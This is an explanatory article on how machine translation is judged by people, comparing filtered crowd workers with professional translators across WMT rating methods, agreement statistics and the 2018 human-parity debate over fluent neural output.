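# Crowd Workers or Professional Translators as Judges of Machine Translation, and Whether Fluent Neural Output Misleads the Crowd

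## How people rate machine translation, and who the raters are

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text or speech from one language into another. Most sentences have more correct translations than anyone can list, so researchers usually ask people to judge which system is better. The largest regular comparison takes place at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006. Its organisers release new texts, teams send back their systems' translations, and human raters judge the results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 whose output the organisers collected from large language models and online translation services. Researchers have long disagreed about who the raters should be. Crowd workers on the internet are cheaper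 and more plentiful than professional translators, but professionals may see errors that other people miss, which matters more now that machine output reads well.

The invented German sentence "Der Arzt riet ihr, das Mittel vorerst nicht abzusetzen" means that a doctor advised a woman not to stop taking her medicine for now. One system might translate it correctly but clumsily as "The doctor has her advised, the medicine for now not to stop." Another might produce the fluent sentence "The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine for the time being," which omits "not" and reverses the advice.

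Researchers describe the difference with two terms. Adequacy, or accuracy, is how fully and correctly a translation conveys the meaning of the source. Fluency is how grammatical and natural the translation is in the target language, regardless of the source. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) traces the distinction to a 1966 report by ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government, which used the terms "fidelity" and "intelligibility". The distinction is still in common use. For *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), a study of a language of northeast India, raters scored preserved meaning and natural, correct grammar separately, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who sees only the English of the medicine example can judge its fluency but has no way of noticing the missing "not".

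How often a translation reads well but gets the meaning wrong depends on the kind of system. Until about 2016 the leading systems were statistical. They learned from large collections of translated text which short phrases tend to correspond, and joined those phrases together. When they failed, the output usually looked broken, with scrambled word order or a missing verb. Neural systems, which replaced them, take in the whole sentence and generate the translation piece by piece, so that each word fits the words before it. Their sentences read smoothly even when the meaning is wrong. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) includes a Chinese news story in which a neural system translated the name of a Hong Kong festival as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the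 next. Most teams at WMT now build on large language models, which are also neural systems but can fail in odder ways. Kocmi and colleagues found that in 2025, systems asked to translate into Maasai often wrote Swahili.

### Who does the rating

Crowd workers sign up on an online platform and earn a fee per task, usually without anyone checking whether they have translation training. Early studies recruited them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where a task could pay as little as one US cent. Researchers generally filter out careless workers. A bilingual non-translator has shown command of both languages in a test but has never trained or worked as a translator. Researchers and students in computational linguistics have also done a great deal of rating, partly because they were available. WMT, for example, got its official ratings from campaign participants up to 2016. A professional translator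 translates for a living, or has a translation degree and industry experience. Studies differ in how strictly they define "professional", so each study's criteria matter.

The word "expert" is more confusing, because papers use it for several of these groups. *Fast, Cheap, and Creative* (Callison-Burch, 2009) compared Mechanical Turk workers with "experts" who were computational linguists developing translation systems, most of them WMT participants. Läubli and colleagues counted such researchers as non-experts, along with crowd workers, and kept "expert" for professional translators. They note in a footnote that this conflicts with Callison-Burch's usage. One study can therefore find that the crowd matches the experts and another that it falls short of them without contradicting each other, because their experts are different people.

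"Expert" has other meanings too. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) contrast translators and bilingual speakers with "experts" trained in one particular method of marking errors. At WMT in 2025, the data company Toloka supplied a "paid expert crowd" made up of bilingual native speakers of the target language who had performed well on its platform. "Crowd" can also be used loosely. The summary of *Experts, Errors, and Context* refers to the "WMT crowd workers" of 2020, but only the Chinese-to-English raters came from a crowd. For English to German, WMT had used a mix of researchers and translators. It is therefore worth checking who the raters were in each study, especially if *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) is right that the choice of annotators may matter more than the rating method.

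### What the rater compares the translation with

In source-based rating, the rater compares the translation with the original text and so has to read both languages. In reference-based rating, the rater compares it with a human translation of the same text, called the reference, and needs only the target language, so far more people can do it. WMT used both methods in 2020. Crowd workers checked translations into English against a reference, while researchers and translators checked translations out of English against the source. Callison-Burch had shown his workers both texts and told them to rely on the reference if they could not read the source.

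A good reference would let an English speaker catch the missing "not" in the medicine example. But raters may mark down a correct translation because its wording differs from the reference, or trust a reference that is itself poor. The organisers of WMT 2018 received several reports of ill-formed references. Läubli and colleagues regard source-based rating as more reliable overall. The choice between reference and source also complicates the dispute about raters. If a study gives crowd workers a reference and professional translators the source, a gap between the groups' ratings could come from who the raters are or from what they were shown.

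### From ranking to marking errors

WMT's first campaigns, in 2006 and 2007, collected separate scores for adequacy and fluency. Relative ranking replaced these scores in 2008. Raters see several systems' translations of the same sentence and order them from best to worst, with ties allowed. People agree more on such comparisons than on absolute scores. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one translation is than another. The top two may differ only by a comma, or the best may be excellent and the next useless.

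Direct Assessment (DA), WMT's official method from 2017, again recorded how much better one translation was than another. The rater sees one translation at a time and scores it on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, with adequacy as the main criterion. Because some raters are harsher than others, the organisers usually standardise the scores. They subtract the rater's average from each score, then divide by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely that person's scores spread. An 80 then counts as below average from a rater who averages 85, but well above average from one who averages 60.

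With only a 0 to 100 slider, each rater has to decide what an 80 means. The Scalar Quality Metric (SQM) uses a 0 to 6 scale with written descriptions. At 6 the meaning and grammar are perfect, at 4 the translation keeps most of the meaning and may have some grammar mistakes, at 2 it misses significant parts, and at 0 it loses nearly all the information. Raters can scroll through the whole document while scoring each segment (a sentence or paragraph). In 2022 WMT added SQM-style descriptions to the 0 to 100 scale.

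Unlike these methods, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) records what is wrong with a translation. In what became the standard version, by Freitag and colleagues, the annotator highlights each error in the text and gives it a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it significantly changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't mislead the reader. A formula, rather than the annotator, determines the score by adding penalties of 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a "non-translation", a segment so garbled that separate errors can't be told apart. Suppose a third system had translated the German sentence as "The doctor advised to her, to stop taking the medicine for the time being."

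| Error | Severity and category | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "not" is missing | major, accuracy | 5 |
| "advised to her" | minor, grammar | 1 |
| comma after "her" | minor, punctuation | 0.1 |
| Total | | 6.1 |

A lower score is better, though some papers print the same numbers with a minus sign. The smooth translation from the start of this section has one major error and scores 5. The clumsy one scores better, at 2.1, because it has only two word-order mistakes and a stray comma.

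That result depends on the weights. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. With a weight of 1, the smooth translation would have won. Scores also depend on length, since a text twice as long has room for twice as many errors. The 2021 study limited this effect by allowing at most five errors per segment, a cap that WMT has since dropped. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM annotation can cost up to about ten times as much as a plain score, because trained annotators charge more and need longer.

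They devised Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a compromise. The rater marks errors as minor or major, without categories, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with those marks in view. Having just marked a mistake should make it harder to overlook when choosing a score. In one of their examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with a verb that means putting something in, and the annotator gave it 70. WMT adopted ESA in 2024 and in 2025 used it for 14 language pairs, with MQM for two more. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant that shows the rater several translations of the same document side by side. WMT (2026) announced contrastive rating for this year's campaign.

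### How to tell whether raters agree

Two groups of raters can agree about systems or about individual segments. For a system-level ranking, researchers average each system's scores over many segments and put the systems in order. Suppose that crowd workers give systems A, B and C average scores of 82, 79 and 70, while professional translators give them 74, 77 and 60. The three systems form three pairs. Both groups put A above C and B above C, but they disagree about A and B. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of pairs:

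(2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. Other papers report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the same order, which is 67% here. Spearman's correlation, another measure of rank agreement, is 0.5 for the same swap, so the three measures can give very different values for the same disagreement.

None of these figures is strong evidence with so few systems, since two random orderings of three systems match perfectly one time in six. The comparison in *Error Span Annotation* covered 13 sets of translations, which form 78 pairs, so a single swap changes pairwise accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. A swap also means less when the two systems are close in quality. WMT tests whether the difference between two systems is larger than chance would readily produce, and groups systems that it cannot separate. If A and B belong to the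 same group, the swap may be just noise.

Agreement is much lower at the segment level, because one rater's lapse or personal dislike directly affects the score. Averaging many ratings removes much of this error, but only where raters err in different directions. If one rater in ten fails to notice, through inattention, that the translation has dropped a "not", a large sample repairs most of the harm. But when nearly every rater misses it because the sentence reads so well, a larger sample only makes the wrong score more precise. Much of the dispute over fluent output is about which of these happens.

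Raters also agree by luck. When two people compare a pair of translations and can choose "A is better", "B is better" or "equal", random clicking produces agreement a third of the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract this. If the two agree on 60% of the pairs, Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

(0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40

A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) follows a common rule of thumb in which values above 0.2 and up to 0.4 are "fair" and "substantial" agreement starts above 0.6.

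For numerical scores, many researchers use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, works with more than two raters, and compares absolute scores. If a mild rater gives three segments 90, 70 and 50, and a harsh one gives them 60, 40 and 20, their rankings are identical and tau is 1, but alpha is only about 0.24 because their scores differ by 30 points on every segment. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667, and translation ratings rarely come near it. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found human agreement on MQM scores well below that minimum. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), segment-level alpha ranged from 0.155 to 0.225. That study still compares systems, on the grounds that individual noise averages out over 5,920 ratings per condition. A ranking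 of systems can therefore be sound even when alpha is low, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgment of a given sentence is reliable.

### What depends on the ratings

Human ratings determine the official ranking of systems at WMT. In 2025 the organisers published a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics, which score translations without human raters. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the human results would be more reliable and would replace it. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for nearly every language pair, but human raters put it considerably lower.

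Human ratings are also the standard for judging automatic metrics. Developers use metrics daily because they can't hire raters for every small change to a system, and a metric counts as good if its scores agree with human ones. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 automatic raters this way, at both the system and the segment level. Developers also train many metrics on human ratings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), for example, describes Google entries built on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2024. If the raters tended to overlook some kind of error, a metric trained on their ratings will probably miss it too, and a test against similar ratings won't reveal the problem. The choice of human ratings can also determine which metric looks best. When Freitag and colleagues replaced WMT's 2020 ratings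 with MQM ratings by professional translators, the ranking of the metrics changed completely.

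## The case that a filtered crowd is enough

Supporters of crowd rating argue that a crowd worker doesn't need to be as good a judge as an expert, because a system's place in a ranking depends on hundreds of ratings. Some workers are too generous and others too harsh, so most of their mistakes cancel out in the average. Workers who don't try are a more serious problem, but researchers can identify them and discard their ratings. The remaining ratings cost so little that a research group can buy far more of them than it could get from experts.

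Experts had also turned out to be less reliable judges than the word "expert" suggests. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* (2015), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues collected WMT's agreement figures for 2011 to 2014. Cohen's kappa between two judges ranged from 0.26 to 0.40. When the same judge compared the same translations twice, kappa was still only 0.41 to 0.58. Most of these judges were researchers with systems in the contest, and they slightly favoured their own systems' output even though nobody told them which it was. WMT had included some crowd workers in 2012 and 2013 and dropped them in 2014 because agreement was so low, but with researchers alone, kappa rose only to 0.37.

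### Ten dollars of ratings

In 2009, Callison-Burch tested the argument by having crowd workers rank the output of 11 systems that translated German news into English, which WMT's judges had already ranked in 2008. He put the same 200 screens, each with five translations, on Mechanical Turk and had five different workers complete every screen. He paid $9.75 in total for the nearly 1,000 tasks.

To measure agreement, he checked whether a worker and an expert had made the same choice for each pair of translations. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, but a single worker agreed with an expert only 41% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.11 for a worker and an expert, compared with 0.37 for two experts.

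He then combined the five workers' rankings of each screen with Schulze's method, a voting procedure for ranked ballots. It produces a single order from the head-to-head preferences and puts first any candidate who beats all the others. Agreement with the experts rose to 53%, and would have risen further if some workers hadn't been so much worse than others. The most active worker had completed 190 tasks, nearly a fifth of the total, and agreed with the experts 32% of the time, about as often as random clicking would.

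Callison-Burch gave better workers more weight, and he tried two ways of identifying them. The first was to compare each worker's first ten judgments with the experts'. The second was to measure how often each worker agreed with the rest of the crowd over the whole data set, which required no expert judgments. With either set of weights, the combined vote of five workers agreed with an expert about as often as another expert did.

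The weights did not matter for ranking the systems. Callison-Burch estimated how well experts' rankings agree by ranking the systems on a fifth of the expert judgments and comparing the result with a ranking from the other four fifths. Spearman's correlation was 0.78. The crowd's rankings correlated with the experts' at roughly 0.73 to 0.80, whether he used one worker per screen or five, weighted or not. The correlation for BLEU, an automatic metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, was only about 0.29. The 0.78 is a rather low benchmark, since a ranking from a fifth of the data is noisy. Even so, crowd judgments costing ten dollars produced roughly the same ranking as those of WMT's researchers.

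He also had workers assess translations less directly. In one experiment, they edited the output of five systems as little as possible until it had the same meaning as a human translation, and he counted the edits. In another, a reading test, some workers wrote questions about ten news articles, others narrowed these to 47, and 25 workers per article answered them after reading a translation. Those who read a human translation got 94% right, and those who read machine translations got between 50% and 85%, depending on the system. Both experiments ranked the five systems in the order he expected from WMT's 2009 evaluation. The reading test is useful in the dispute about fluent errors because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error. A reader of the smooth translation in the medicine example would answer that the doctor told the woman to stop taking her medicine, and the grader would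 mark that wrong.

When he paid crowd workers to translate sentences themselves, many pasted in the output of an online translation system, and he had to pay a second group of workers to catch them.

### Bilingual workers against a professional

Callison-Burch's experts were developers of translation systems, and his workers could consult a reference translation. *Crowdsourcing for Evaluating Machine Translation Quality* (Goto, Lin and Ishida, 2014) came closer to comparing workers with professionals. It used 10 Chinese sentences from patents, each translated into English by 23 systems. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the Chinese sentence but no reference, and scored the 230 translations from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency. For comparison, one evaluator per translation, whom the paper describes only as a bilingual professional, scored adequacy, and a native speaker of English scored fluency.

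Workers had to be in the United States and pass a test. They scored ten translations of one sentence, and their scores needed a correlation of at least 0.4 with the professional's. The researchers needed two weeks to find 14 workers. They paid $2 for scoring 23 translations, or about $18 an hour.

| What they compared | Measure | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translations | average difference in points | 0.63 | 0.68 |
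| The 23 translations of one sentence | average correlation | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| The 23 systems, averaged over 10 sentences | correlation | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The crowd's average fluency scores for single translations clustered in the middle of the scale, with 56% between 2.5 and 3.5, while the native speaker gave a 3 to only 24% of the translations. Workers also scored poor translations higher than the professional did. Within a single source sentence, the correlation between the crowd's and the professional's adequacy scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.93, partly because the professional sometimes hardly distinguished between translations, giving 17 of the 23 versions of one sentence the same score of 2. Averaging over the ten sentences removed much of the disagreement, and both the crowd and the professional picked the same system as the best. Goto and colleagues concluded that crowd rating is useful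 for choosing a system but less dependable for judging a given translation.

Ten sentences are a small sample, and the entrance test had already selected workers who agreed with the professional to some extent. The workers' average scores also put two translations of one sentence in the wrong order. The first, which the researchers considered grammatical, omitted part of the meaning. It got a 2 for adequacy from the professional and an average of 3.5 from the crowd. The second had grammatical slips but kept the meaning, and it got a 5 from the professional and an average of 2.83 from the crowd. Goto and colleagues suggest that the instructions should have separated adequacy from fluency more clearly, and that the workers knew too little about patents. Whatever the cause, adding more workers who judged the same way would not have corrected the order.

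### Finding careless workers without experts

Graham and colleagues wanted a filter that required no expert ratings, because experts agreed so little. They also didn't want to penalize workers for being unusually strict, as long as they were consistently strict. Their method, which became Direct Assessment, developed from work on fluency ratings alone, which Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) described in *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency*.

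The worker sees a slider without numbers, marked only at the middle and the quarter points. For adequacy, the screen shows the reference in grey and one translation in black, and the worker rates how well the black text expresses the meaning of the grey. Workers rate fluency in separate batches, without a reference. They can't return to an earlier screen, and nothing on the page indicates that a machine wrote the text. The text is shown as an image to make it harder for cheaters to have a program read it and fill in the scores.

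A batch has 100 items: 70 ordinary system translations, 10 human reference translations, 10 exact repeats of system translations from the same batch, and 10 deliberately damaged copies of system translations. At least 40 other items separate a repeated or damaged item from the original, so the worker is unlikely to remember the earlier score. In adequacy batches, the software damages a translation by deleting a run of words whose length depends on the length of the sentence. "The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine for the time being" has 13 words, so the software would delete four, leaving perhaps "The doctor advised her to stop the time being." In fluency batches, it copies two of the words elsewhere in the sentence.

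Graham and colleagues then measured how far each worker's score fell when the translation was a damaged copy, and how much it changed when the translation was an exact repeat. A careful worker scores the damaged copies clearly lower and gives the repeats nearly the same score as before, while someone who clicks at random produces similar differences for both. The researchers compared the two sets of differences with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks them all by size and measures whether those from damaged copies cluster at the top. They discarded all of a worker's scores if chance alone would produce such a cluster 5% of the time or more.

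They tried the method on the Spanish-to-English and English-to-Spanish systems from WMT's 2012 contest, and the filter removed a great many people.

| Ratings | Workers | Passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, adequacy | 319 | 94 |
| Spanish to English, fluency | 102 | 54 |
| English to Spanish, adequacy | 45 | 21 |
| English to Spanish, fluency | 37 | 22 |

Filtering kept 41,000 of about 82,000 adequacy judgments. The repeats then served as a second check, which only two more workers failed, both in fluency. Some rejected workers had probably tried but were not consistent enough, and the researchers refused payment only when they had no doubt that a worker was cheating or extremely careless. For Spanish-to-English adequacy, they accepted 410 batches but could use only 192.

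Even with this waste, the ratings cost about $40 per system for each language direction and each of the two criteria, partly because the pay was very low. Workers earned $0.90 for an adequacy batch, which took more than 40 minutes at the Spanish-to-English average of 25.5 seconds per item. That is under $1.30 an hour, about a fourteenth of what Goto and colleagues' bilingual workers had earned. The researchers kept the pay low because payments of $1 or more per batch attracted more workers whose ratings they had to discard.

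Finally, the researchers standardised the scores. This changed little, because every batch contained roughly equal numbers of translations from each system, so a harsh worker marked them all down. The resulting ranking was similar to WMT's own from 2012, with a few exceptions. For Spanish to English, WMT's judges had ranked one system significantly above another, while the crowd found no difference in adequacy and preferred the lower-ranked system for fluency. For English to Spanish, the crowd ratings did not support three of the significant differences WMT had found.

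The crowd ratings also separated more systems. The 12 Spanish-to-English systems form 66 pairs. With 475 judgments per system, WMT's relative rankings showed significant differences in 13 pairs, while the same number of the crowd's slider ratings showed them in 46. In both directions, the crowd's ratings identified an outright winner, which WMT's judges had been unable to do.

A good evaluation method should also be repeatable. Graham, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Evaluation of Document-level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, ran a crowd evaluation of whole documents twice, and the two sets of scores correlated at above 0.9. The usual standard in that field, based on people's hand corrections of the machine's translations, cost 10 to 20 times as much. Averaging scores across a system's output doesn't help when judging single segments, so Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015),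 in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, used many ratings of the same segment.

### From trial to official method

WMT tried Direct Assessment in 2016 alongside its official ranking, which that year came entirely from researchers. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, report that 1,307 crowd workers rated adequacy and 735 passed the filter. Of those 735, 98% were also consistent on exact repeats. The software damaged items differently this time, replacing a run of words with a random phrase from elsewhere in the reference document.

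The crowd's adequacy scores closely matched the researchers' official scores. For translation into English, Pearson's correlation, which measures how close two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship, ranged from 0.92 for Romanian to 0.997 for Czech. For English to Russian it was 0.975. One very bad system can inflate the correlation, because almost anyone can tell it is the worst. Without the worst system, the published scores still correlate at about 0.98 for Czech to English, but for Russian to English the correlation falls from 0.96 to about 0.78.

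Much of the disagreement over Russian concerns a rule-based system, which translates with grammar rules and dictionaries. The researchers ranked it ninth of ten, while the crowd ranked it fifth for adequacy (how well it kept the meaning) and ninth for fluency. The gap may come from the scoring method rather than the raters, since the researchers had to combine adequacy and fluency in one ranking and the crowd scored them separately.

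Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, estimated that WMT's ranking method took about eight hours of work for every system a team submitted, and that collecting 500 slider ratings would take two and a half. Crowd workers could do all the rating of translations into English. Mechanical Turk had too few workers for most other languages, with English to Russian the one exception in the trial, so researchers had to keep judging those translations. WMT (2017) then announced Direct Assessment as its official human evaluation. The organisers kept it the following year, and *Findings of the 2018 conference on machine translation WMT18* (2018) reports that they collected ratings both from researchers and on Mechanical Turk.

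### What more ratings can't remove

The case for the crowd depends on errors that differ from worker to worker. A rating consists of three parts:

rating = quality + shared bias + noise

More ratings reduce the noise that varies from one rating to the next, but not the bias that the workers share. That bias can reverse the ranking of two systems if the crowd overrates one more than the other, but not if it overrates both equally.

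Suppose that ratings of a system vary with a standard deviation of 25 points on the 0 to 100 scale. With n independent ratings of each system, the standard error of the difference between their averages, which is the typical size of the remaining noise, is

25 × √(2/n)

That gives 1.77 points for 400 ratings of each system and 0.35 points for 10,000. Suppose also that system A is truly 3 points better than system B, but the crowd overrates B by 4 points because its mistakes are hard to see. As ratings accumulate, the crowd's averages will approach a 1-point lead for B.

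| Ratings per system | Standard error | Chance that A comes first, no shared bias | Chance that A comes first, B overrated by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4 | 53% | 49% |
| 400 | 1.77 | 96% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

A few hundred noisy ratings are enough to rank the systems correctly if the raters share no bias, as the defenders say, but with shared bias, 400 ratings would give the right order less than half the time. With 10,000, the researchers would almost certainly rank B first, wrongly, and the difference would usually be statistically significant. The 46 significant differences in the Spanish-to-English experiment show that the ratings contained little noise relative to the differences between systems, but a shared preference for some systems would also have produced significant differences. Repeating the experiment doesn't rule out shared bias either,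 because a second crowd with the same bias would reproduce the result.

The filter also doesn't remove bias that workers share. Any worker who reads the sentence will mark down "The doctor advised her to stop the time being", because it is visibly broken. The same worker may give a high score to "The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine for the time being", which is fluent but omits the "not" before "to stop". A worker can pass the filter by noticing four missing words and still overlook every fluent mistranslation in the batch. Standardising scores corrects for workers who are generous to everything, but not for those who are generous to fluent sentences. Callison-Burch's weighting by agreement with the crowd could even make matters worse. If four workers overlook the missing "not" and one notices it, the careful worker disagrees with the rest and loses influence.

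Researchers could make the filter stricter by planting errors that read well, for instance by deleting only the word "not". Someone would then have to choose changes that alter the meaning but keep the grammar intact, which is harder to automate than deleting a run of words.

Defenders can reply that the task itself protects against this kind of bias. In Direct Assessment, the worker has a correct translation on the screen and so can notice the missing "not", and fluency only breaks ties between systems with equal adequacy. The 2016 trial offers some support. Among the ten Russian-to-English systems, the crowd rated the University of Edinburgh's neural system first for fluency but only sixth for adequacy, while the researchers ranked it fifth overall. These workers evidently did not just reward the smoothest English, but this is only one system, and they may still have scored it a few points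 too high. Graham, Haddow and Koehn developed the argument about the task further in 2020.

Another reply is that a bias peculiar to the crowd would have made crowd workers disagree with the experts, and the comparisons in 2009, 2012 and 2016 found little disagreement. The experts in all three were mainly researchers who build translation systems, so this is good evidence against any bias that such researchers don't share, but it can't reveal errors that both groups overlook. Among these studies, only Goto and colleagues used a professional evaluator, on ten sentences from patents. No larger comparison with professional translators on strong neural systems appeared until Freitag and colleagues' in 2021.

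## The case that fluent output needs professional translators

In 2020 Läubli and colleagues objected that the findings in favour of crowd workers came from older systems and may not hold for neural ones, and that the developers who had served as experts aren't usually translators. Critics of crowd rating say that professional translators read the source closely, know from experience where translations go wrong, and notice small shifts of meaning, while other people tend to accept a sentence that reads well. A professional who checks "The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine for the time being" against the German will notice that the English leaves out "nicht". A bilingual reader who isn't a translator might understand the German, see that both sentences are about a doctor, a woman and her medicine, and give the translation a high score.

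If the critics are right, people without translation training should score machine output higher than professionals do and see less difference between it and a good human translation. Several studies tested these predictions between 2017 and 2020. The studies are now of historical interest, because the systems they tested are long out of date and most of them translated each sentence without regard to the rest of the text. But the results persuaded many researchers that they should reconsider the choice of raters.

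### Online courses in eleven languages

The earliest of these studies came from TraMOOC, a European-funded project on machine translation for online courses, which first had to choose between a statistical and a neural system. *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators* (Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on 1,000 segments of English course material. For each target language, two or three professional translators corrected the output and rated its fluency and adequacy from 1 to 4. *Recent Developments* (Moorkens and Georgakopoulou, 2017) gives the share of ratings in the upper half of each scale and the number of segments the translators left unchanged.

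| Target language | System | Fluency of 3 or 4 | Adequacy of 3 or 4 | Segments left unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | statistical | 54.2% | 73.5% | 60 |
| | neural | 67.6% | 66.4% | 187 |
| Greek | statistical | 65.0% | 89.0% | 72 |
| | neural | 75.0% | 89.0% | 137 |
| Portuguese | statistical | 73.8% | 94.7% | 126 |
| | neural | 79.5% | 97.1% | 156 |
| Russian | statistical | 60.2% | 72.8% | 70 |
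| | neural | 75.1% | 77.5% | 152 |

Fluency improved in all four languages, while adequacy improved less or not at all. In German, the neural system's sentences read better but kept less of the meaning, the combination that worries the critics. However, the differences in average fluency and adequacy were not statistically significant.

The translators also worked hardly any faster, even though they had fewer sentences to correct. Their speed rose from 0.21 to 0.22 words per second in German and stayed at 0.14 in Russian. Moorkens and Georgakopoulou note that errors in neural output are "more difficult to spot". If fluent errors slow down professionals who are looking for them, less careful readers could easily miss them, but this experiment didn't test such readers.

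The project then turned to crowd workers on the platform CrowdFlower for all 11 of the project's language pairs. As Moorkens and Georgakopoulou describe the plan, workers would first correct the machine's translation, without seeing the other questions in case those influenced their corrections. They would then rate fluency and adequacy and mark errors. Test questions would catch careless workers, and professionals at Deluxe Media, one of the project's partners, would evaluate 5 to 10% of the material for comparison.

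Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues published the comparison later in 2017 as *Crowdsourcing for NMT Evaluation: Professional Translators versus the Crowd*. In every language pair, the crowd tended to score the machine's output higher than the professionals did for both fluency and adequacy, and the crowd made very few corrections. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (*Attaining the Unattainable?*, 2018) and Läubli and colleagues both cite this result as a main reason for preferring professionals, without giving the size of the gap. Uniformly higher scores wouldn't change a ranking.

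Castilho and colleagues' explanation was that people without knowledge of translation may not notice the subtle differences that make one version more suitable than another, and that they accept the machine's version of a hard sentence instead of trying to improve it. The higher scores fit this explanation well, but crowd workers may also have left sentences unedited because corrections take time and bring no extra pay. Among the problems they had met with the crowd, Moorkens and Georgakopoulou list workers who gave a translation a low score but changed nothing in it, so these workers had evidently seen that something was wrong.

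Where too few crowd workers signed up, the project's remedies included raising pay, accepting workers with lower platform ratings, and making the test questions easier. This crowd may therefore have been less carefully screened than the one that passed Graham and colleagues' filter. Both groups judged the same kind of output with the same editing instructions, so the study varied the raters and not the texts or the context. But the professionals differed from the crowd in pay and recruitment as well as in training.

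### A claim of human parity

The question of who should rate became prominent in 2018, when researchers at Microsoft announced that their neural system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues based this claim on ratings by bilingual crowd workers, who compared each translation with the Chinese source and scored it from 0 to 100. The workers saw the sentences one at a time in random order, without the rest of the news story.

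Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations of the same test set, and their best system met that definition. They followed the best practice of the time and released all their data so that others could check the result. They also applied quality controls to the crowd workers, although Toral and colleagues point out that Hassan's team gave no details of how they selected the workers or how well the workers knew the two languages.

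Careless raters obscure differences in quality, which makes it harder to rank translation systems but easier to claim parity with human translators, since that claim rests on finding no difference. Raters who clicked at random would, on average, judge any system to be as good as a human translator. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) also remark in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that the word "parity" suggests evidence that two things are equal, when researchers have only failed to show that they differ.

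Similar claims followed. The organisers of WMT 2018 reported that the best English-to-Czech system scored significantly higher than the human reference translation, but they warned readers against treating this as proof of parity. They suggested instead that WMT's evaluation method needed an update.

### Translators and researchers rate the same sentences

Toral and colleagues suspected three weaknesses in Microsoft's evaluation: raters without translation training, sentences without context, and source texts that were themselves translations. To test them, they took 49 of the news stories, with 503 sentences, and had five people rank three translations of each sentence. One was the professional translation Microsoft had ordered, and the other two came from Microsoft's system and Google Translate. The raters saw each Chinese source sentence with the ones immediately before and after it, and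 worked through each story in order.

Two of the five were professional translators from Chinese to English, one a native speaker of English and the other of Chinese. The other three were researchers in language technology, all native speakers of Chinese with advanced English and no translation qualifications. One of these three rated only the first 18 stories. Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method originally designed for rating players from the results of their games. These are the scores for the 299 sentences from stories originally in Chinese:

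| Translation | Professional translators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

Both groups ranked the translations in the same order, but the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's system, while the researchers put it only 0.38 ahead. The gap was statistically significant for the professionals but not for the researchers, so by Microsoft's own definition only the researchers found parity. Toral and colleagues concluded that non-experts disregard the subtleties of translation. Castilho said in *Is Neural MT on par with human translation?*, an article from the translation company RWS, that the professionals' assessments had been "more thorough".

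The professionals also agreed with each other more. Cohen's kappa was 0.254 between the two translators and 0.130 among the researchers, and no pair of researchers agreed as much as the translators did. Both values are low, and the first comes from a single pair. Toral and colleagues had also expected the researchers' scores to have wider margins of error, which would indicate greater uncertainty. The researchers' margin was 16% wider for the human translation but 11% narrower for Microsoft's system, and the total across all three translations was almost the same for both groups.

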